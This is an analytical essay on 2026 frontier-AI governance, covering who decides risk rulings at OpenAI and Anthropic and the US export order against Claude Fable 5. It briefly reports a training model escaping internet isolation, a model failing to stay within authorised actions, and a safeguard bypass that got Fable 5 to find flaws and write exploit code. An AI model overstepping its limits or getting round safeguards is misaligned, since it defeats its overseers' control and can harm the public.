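Glaese explained the Critical finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and Pachocki spoke about the urgency of the work. Neither claimed to have made the decision. The three posts use "we" throughout and leave out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether its members agreed, whether Altman or a designated person took the final decision, and whether the Safety and Security Committee approved it. One can infer from the framework that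 leadership decided, but not who in leadership did. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named owner for every consequential decision, and the public has not been given one for this decision.

The changes OpenAI announced in August did not fill this gap. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of the company's main security document. The OpenAI post it reported on, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers isolating models from the internet, monitoring them and training them to behave as intended, but it does not cover who decides.

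By November OpenAI had added a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release, and had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still includes both bodies, but the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. That is looser than the April 2025 text, under which the group reviews the Capabilities Report for every model the framework covers. The 2026 text is a summary in a blog post, so it is unclear whether the group still has that duty.

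### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's executives therefore acted on a finding about the model's behaviour, without the usual determination that it had crossed a capability threshold. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

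Here too the public does not know who decided. OpenAI evidently sees the value of recording such decisions. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reports that the company's new guidelines for training frontier models suggest having approvals, accountability and a way for staff to register dissent before a training run. A published record of that kind for Astra would answer most of the open questions about who ruled on it.

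### Speed and self-interest

OpenAI's record in 2026 supports the argument that executives can act faster than an outside body that first has to ask for the evidence. The company reached its conclusion about Astra one night and published it the next day. On 20 September a model in training got round the barriers that kept it off the internet, and OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

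Executives also accepted burdensome safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and it says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Together with the shelved model, this is good evidence that executives will not always find a reason to release.

The Astra ruling is weaker evidence that the arrangement works, because the public mostly sees the rulings that led to a delay. If executives wrongly ruled that a model was below a threshold, the release would go ahead on time and outsiders might never learn of the mistake, since test results as inconclusive as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol would not reveal it. The conflict of interest is most dangerous in those cases. The Hugging Face incident had also made leniency riskier by the time of the Astra ruling, since another breach would have brought more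 scrutiny, so executives may be less cautious in a quieter year than they were in August.

A Critical finding has also restricted OpenAI less than the phrase "halt further development" implies. OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days after rating it Critical. On 5 November the company released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model had helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A Critical rating may even attract customers who want to find flaws before attackers do. In cybersecurity the rating now leads to restricted access, and the executives who give the rating also decide how strict the restrictions are.

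Outside checks could make up for some of this, but OpenAI has promised few. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons. Overall scores ran from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. The policies largely lacked independent oversight. Only four companies' policies mentioned a dedicated risk executive or anything close to one, and OpenAI's was not among them. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who work within a company but check the work of other teams.

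Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "as appropriate", which let a company decide later whether to act. OpenAI's promises of outside validation are similarly conditional. It will work with independent evaluators if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". It may have outsiders test its safeguards on similar terms, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion. None of these clauses gives outsiders a right to see a model or requires leadership to wait for their answer.

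The study graded companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and the scoring involved judgement. OpenAI has done more than it promised in writing. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside groups began work inside the company in November. But a firm promise would matter most for a model that OpenAI did not want outsiders to examine, and the framework leaves that choice to OpenAI.

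## Anthropic: executives decide, under a board and a trust

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final ruling. They act under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), it was the first frontier safety policy from any company. Anthropic's many revisions to the policy since then matter as much as the rulings made under it.

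### From draft to ruling

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" both on whether the assessment is adequate and on what to develop or release.

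The officer also approves individual releases, checks large contracts against the policy, receives reports of violations and decides what the policy means. These duties resemble a judge's, but the officer is an employee, and nothing in the policy prevents the chief executive from replacing an officer over an unwelcome decision.

After the two executives make the decision, it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already create. This exception is sensible, because a company could use that argument to excuse almost any release. But the officer interprets the policy, so the officer presumably decides whether Anthropic relied on the argument heavily enough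 to require approval.

Outside reviewers also get involved late. They receive the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their criticisms within 30 days. Anthropic picks the reviewers with the Trust's approval and excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with its staff. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one.

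| Body | Part in a ruling | Limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make the determination, decide the consequence and propose changes to the policy | Need the board's approval to change the policy |
| Board | Approves changes to the policy | Usually learns of a ruling afterwards |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, and can ask for an outside review | Has only an advisory role in changes to the policy |
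| Outside reviewers | Publish their assessment of a Risk Report | Cannot delay or reverse a release |

At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and any report about the officer must go to at least one board member. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the rulings were right.

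### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally put the public's interests ahead of profit. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, that form of company does not make directors accountable to the public. Anthropic created the Trust to try to provide that accountability. Its members hold no shares in Anthropic, and they elect and can remove four of the board's seven directors.

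The design calls for five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve through the financial crisis of 2008, brought the number to four when he joined in July 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The others were Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who comes from global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who has a background in law and international affairs. They have considerable experience running and overseeing institutions, but none is known mainly for technical work on AI. If the executives told them that a model fell just short of a threshold, they would need outside help to challenge that judgment, so their new power to ask for a review is more useful than it may look. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", which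 gives the company some influence over who oversees it.

The Trust's main power is also slow to use. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It would have to act through the directors it elects, who did not hold a majority of the board in early October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board with one of the Trust's four seats vacant, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie. He might therefore have had the deciding vote in a dispute over one of his own rulings, although the Trust could have prevented this by filling its seat.

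According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of two of the Trust's directors: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan comes from an industry in which a regulator has to approve products.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Trust's single Class T share still elects four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported. The larger change was for the seven co-founders, who now jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. New investors cannot outvote them, so a shareholder campaign for faster releases would probably fail. But this does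 not protect against a bad ruling by the founders themselves, one of whom is the chief executive.

It is less clear how secure the Trust is. Its designers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people the Trust oversees could overrule it without outside investors' support.

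### CB-1, CB-2 and what follows from them

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 covers new weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the AI models of 2023, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can take that specialist's place through the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it.

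The safeguards for CB-1 are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. They also include exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights.

A CB-2 ruling adds surprisingly little to Anthropic's commitments. The company promises to extend protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to send policymakers advice on the most worrying routes to a weapon. A separate column of the policy recommends that the whole industry do much more at CB-2, including security that could keep out well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not commit to meeting that recommendation unilaterally. A CB-2 ruling would be embarrassing and bring some extra work, but it would not by itself stop a release.

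### Three rulings

When Anthropic decided on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required the stronger ones unless it could make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it switched on ASL-3 as a precaution without finding that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. Part of the evidence was the test in which people wrote weapons plans. The later laboratory trial did not rule out the danger either, so it does not show that the precaution was a mistake.

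In June 2026, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, judging it to be below CB-2. It also said that without safeguards the model could give significant uplift (extra ability) to well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm. The two statements are compatible, because a model can make an expert team faster and better without replacing the specialist the team lacks. But someone has to judge when strong help amounts to replacement, and a test score is seldom enough to decide that.

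The wording of the threshold made a difference here. In March 2025 Anthropic had set its higher weapons threshold at a model that could substantially uplift the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". The uplift Anthropic described in Mythos 5 sounds close to that, though the groups it had in mind were not necessarily states. On 26 May 2026, shortly before the ruling, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons, which now depends on whether a model could replace a specialist. It said the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". There is a real argument for the new test, since almost any good reference tool gives an expert some uplift, but the test also makes a model less likely to reach the threshold.

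In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and that there had been no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research. The CB-1 finding changed little, because Anthropic was already using ASL-3 safeguards. The finding on research speed mattered more, because a model that crosses the threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable" under the policy, and only models in that class can trigger the compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay.

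That threshold has two versions. A model crosses the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

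In July, Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to that pace, they would have doubled the speed of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself, and that a steady overall pace suggests this has not begun. A critic could answer that such a model has already shown the dangerous ability, and that progress might accelerate if the underlying slowdown ended.

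In October, a month after the ruling, METR estimated that the pace of progress was almost exactly at the threshold, and its researcher Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it. If the test were whether Anthropic could rule out a doubling, as it would have been under the 2025 policy, METR's estimate would require the stronger safeguards. The current policy depends instead on what Anthropic believes or concludes, so the company can still conclude that it has not crossed the threshold.

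### The promise to pause

Anthropic's early policies appeared to require the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, described the system as implicitly requiring a temporary pause in training in that case. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors.

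| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All rivals with highly capable models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

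The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This is arguably both the most likely case and the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case and says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, but its strength depends on how much a pause by one leading company would influence rivals and governments, which nobody has measured. Every other company could make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

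The employee who led the rewrite defended it on different grounds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the warning was not enough, because many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

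GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow in practice, though it leaves open whether the change will do good overall. A promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure gave outsiders false comfort. But breaking a clear promise would have been public and led to resignations and questions from lawmakers. Under the new text, Anthropic can go ahead in the same circumstances without breaking a promise.

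On the day of the stock-market listing, Amodei made a broader promise. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. The message made no exception for cases where rivals are careless, but it is not part of the policy. Mowshowitz takes the share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but that any slowdown has to involve the whole industry, which is closer to the policy. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which The Tech Portal puts $69.8 billion within the next 12 months, so a long delay would be much harder to afford than it was in 2023.

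### Rewriting the rules between rulings

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is a stronger check than OpenAI's executives face. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is only consulted. Three times, Anthropic changed the policy before making a ruling that the change made easier or might have made easier.

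| Change to the policy | Ruling that followed |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | May 2025: Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Opus 4 |
| 26 May 2026: Anthropic revises the threshold for novel weapons | June 2026: Mythos 5 is below CB-2 |
| 8 July 2026: Anthropic narrows the threshold for automated research | September 2026: no sustained doubling by the time of Opus 5.5 |

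The order of events does not prove that Anthropic changed the rules to get the answers it wanted. People notice flaws in a rule when they are about to use it, and some of Anthropic's reasons for the changes are good. For the first change, it argued that the main biological danger came from many users getting round the filters, so a few employees who might steal the model mattered less. Other revisions went against the executives' interests, including the one that gave the Trust its power to ask for outside reviews.

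When Anthropic changes its own rules, outsiders cannot tell whether it is fixing a flaw or doing what is convenient. In February 2026 it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. An independent body might have made the same change for the same reasons, but people would have had less cause to doubt it.

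Anthropic also recommends in its policy that third parties eventually decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreement, but the two executives can still release the model.

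## The US government: the NSA director's designations and the order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Secretary used export-control law to issue a compulsory order, which led the company to switch the model off worldwide. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June to set up a voluntary standing process for judging such models, but his agencies had until August to build it. That process depends on the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

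### The NSA director's power to designate a model

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies were the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government. Because the tests and threshold cover only cyber capabilities, a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model on that ground.

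The order's wording leaves some doubt about what the NSA director decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), both critical of the order, take it to mean that the director also rules on each model. That reading is probably right, since the order names no other official to make that ruling. The director would then both set the threshold and decide whether each model meets it, using tests that the NSA helped to develop.

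Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's assistant for science and technology, who both work in the White House, and the head of CISA. The director may also need to consult others from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. All these officials answer to the president. The director does not have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the government's civilian AI testers, though NIST has a say in how the agencies design the process.

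A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The general public may wait longer, since this early release is only for selected organisations. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access, and the order sets no deadline for the director's ruling.

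A designation does not oblige the developer to do anything, and this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing an AI model. But that limit applies only to this part, and the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export-control law. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thought a designation was wrong could not sue under it.

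### The secret framework

The agencies' deadline fell on 1 August. Three days earlier, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that the framework was nearly final, though it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including who had access to the text and whether participating companies could still share models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would greatly affect the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before their release.

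De Mooy wrote in early August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret, but gave no official reason. Hickok's reason for classifying the tests is that adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the US government can and cannot detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them. These are good reasons to hide the questions and the detailed results, but they do not explain why the government would hide how long a review lasts or how a developer can object.

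De Mooy argues that the threshold could be public too. For decades, the government has published export-control limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could tell whether their products were covered, while keeping its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because measuring cyber capability, unlike checking the length of a key, requires the tests that the government wants to protect. She therefore proposes publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a designation and the standard of evidence, along with a simple public screen, such as a compute threshold, to warn developers that a review is likely.

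Outsiders know little about how the NSA has used its new role. In late August a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), but its deputy director did not name the companies taking part. If the director has designated any model, neither the agency nor a developer appears to have announced it.

### The government's own testers

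The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing team at NIST. It has voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models before release, which makes it the closest American counterpart to the British institute. Days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Hickok and De Mooy both repeat this report without first-hand evidence. However, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) confirmed in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why.

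The centre still gives general advice. On 16 October it and the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. But general advice cannot replace findings about particular models. Those findings would let outsiders compare a company's claims, or a ruling by the NSA director, with a separate civilian test.

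CAISI is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April its director lost the job within days, the next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also acts as its director. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it attention and money. Both could happen, and the extra money would do less good if the findings stayed secret.

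### The order against Fable 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence before any foreign national may use either model, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stays off |
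| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Nobody in the dispute denied that the underlying model was highly capable at cyberattacks. The parties disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards prevented the public from using those capabilities.

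Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked American users as well.

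Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that Lutnick based the order on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about products that foreign military intelligence might use. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it went beyond the law.

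### What the government alleged and what Anthropic disputed

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true, because he named the risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that it existed.

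Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said that the company had received only verbal evidence. From these conversations, Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found that requests phrased in a certain way led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

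The company called the order a misunderstanding. It said that outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. It had designed the safeguards to also refuse many harmless requests, so that a small failure would usually let through something harmless. On this view, the Amazon researchers had got the model to answer some of those harmless requests but had not reached its dangerous capabilities.

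Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the bypass gave a foreign spy service nothing it could not already get elsewhere, and the order withdrew a useful product without removing a danger. But Anthropic made the comparison itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. Its statement of 12 June had also described only the discovery of minor flaws, not the attack code.

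Outsiders cannot settle the technical argument because the government never published its side and there is no agreed standard for judging it. Executive Order 14409 called for a capability threshold, but the Fable dispute was about how serious a failure of safeguards has to be before the government should act. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much it adds to tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. It would still need a score at which the government steps in, and the companies drafting it would benefit if that score were high.

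### The tip from Amazon

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before Lutnick sent the letter. Amazon's motives are hard to guess because it develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but also sells access to Claude through its cloud business and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A rival has good reason to search hard for flaws, and the ones it reports may be real, but a government ought to check them before acting.

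It is unclear whether anyone did so before 12 June. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, answered questions about the order at a congressional hearing in July. He would neither confirm nor deny the story about Jassy (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his own office had done the analysis, he replied that assessments were CAISI's job. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, since this kind of letter did not require it.

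CAISI's clearest role came at the end. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. According to the company, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this verdict, and CAISI was no longer publishing assessments that might confirm it. If it is accurate, it is awkward for Lutnick, because he acted either against the view of his own department's experts or before they had finished testing.

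### How the restrictions ended

An annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June named the organisations that could have Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick presenting the ruling as his own: "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place." The model with fewer safeguards was therefore back in use before the one with more, which makes sense if the danger came from who was using the model.

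Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, citing his export-control office's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. DW reported that Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

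Anthropic separately promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and provide computing power. These promises could improve later rulings because they address CAISI's lack of time and resources. They also show how much the government can obtain from a company after shutting down its main product, without having to prove that the shutdown was justified.

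Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would block more harmless coding requests than before, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* notes that some users complained of worse performance within days of the model's return.

### Evidence, notice, reasons, time limits and appeal

| | Process under Executive Order 14409 | Order against Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Classified cyber tests, with results shared with developers "as appropriate" | A report from Amazon researchers and, according to Kessler, the government's own unpublished evaluation |
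| Notice | The developer comes forward before release, but has no public threshold to go by | About 90 minutes, three days after release |
| Reasons | The order requires none | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no supporting facts |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access, but no deadline for a ruling | "Until further notice" |
| Appeal | The order provides none | Anthropic could apply for a licence, without published criteria for getting one |

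The standing process gives developers better notice. A developer that learns of a problem before release can fix it without cutting off customers who already depend on the model. The public text of the order gives developers no more explanation or opportunity to appeal than Anthropic got, though the secret framework may add deadlines or a way to object.

Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about most of the same gaps. Their twelve questions to Lutnick, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), included which technical tests the order was based on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. An appeal body would ask the same questions, but the members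 could only request answers and could not suspend the order while they waited.

In the fair version De Mooy describes, the government would have to choose from a short list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a delay of fixed length, and give written reasons. A developer could appeal to a different authority. When the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

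Release by default is the most debatable part of this. It stops a slow agency from holding back a harmless model indefinitely, but it also lets a dangerous model through if the agency is too slow or underfunded to test it in time, and it gives developers a reason to make the tests harder to finish. A sensible compromise might allow one extension if the testers say in writing what they still need to find out and how long it will take.

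### How voluntary the process is

Members of Congress asked Kessler why the next company would come forward if nothing obliged it to. He answered that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409. Companies that skip the voluntary process therefore face the threat of an order like the one against Fable. Conner calls this a de facto licensing system, which seems fair. The clause against mandatory licensing prevents an agency from requiring a permit under Executive Order 14409, but it does not stop Kessler's office from restricting a company that does not take part.

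Another release in June shows that the government can get access to a model restricted without a formal ruling. On 26 June a developer that Mayer Brown does not name said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step. The developer was apparently OpenAI, since De Mooy describes a two-week restricted release of GPT-5.6. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had approved access by August, and that the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. She adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days begin or what happens when they end.

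A request like this avoids a shutdown, and OpenAI lost only two weeks. But because it leaves no decision to review, a company that agrees has nothing to appeal, and a smaller firm that the government leaves off the list of partners may never learn why.

### The case for acting fast and in secret

The argument for acting quickly is strongest when a dangerous product is already available. If the Amazon technique had unlocked the underlying model's full abilities, attackers could have used it while officials consulted other departments. They could also have learned where to look from a public warning. Anthropic had said in April that releasing an earlier Mythos model to the public could have severe consequences, and Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, observes that the government was taking the company's warnings seriously.

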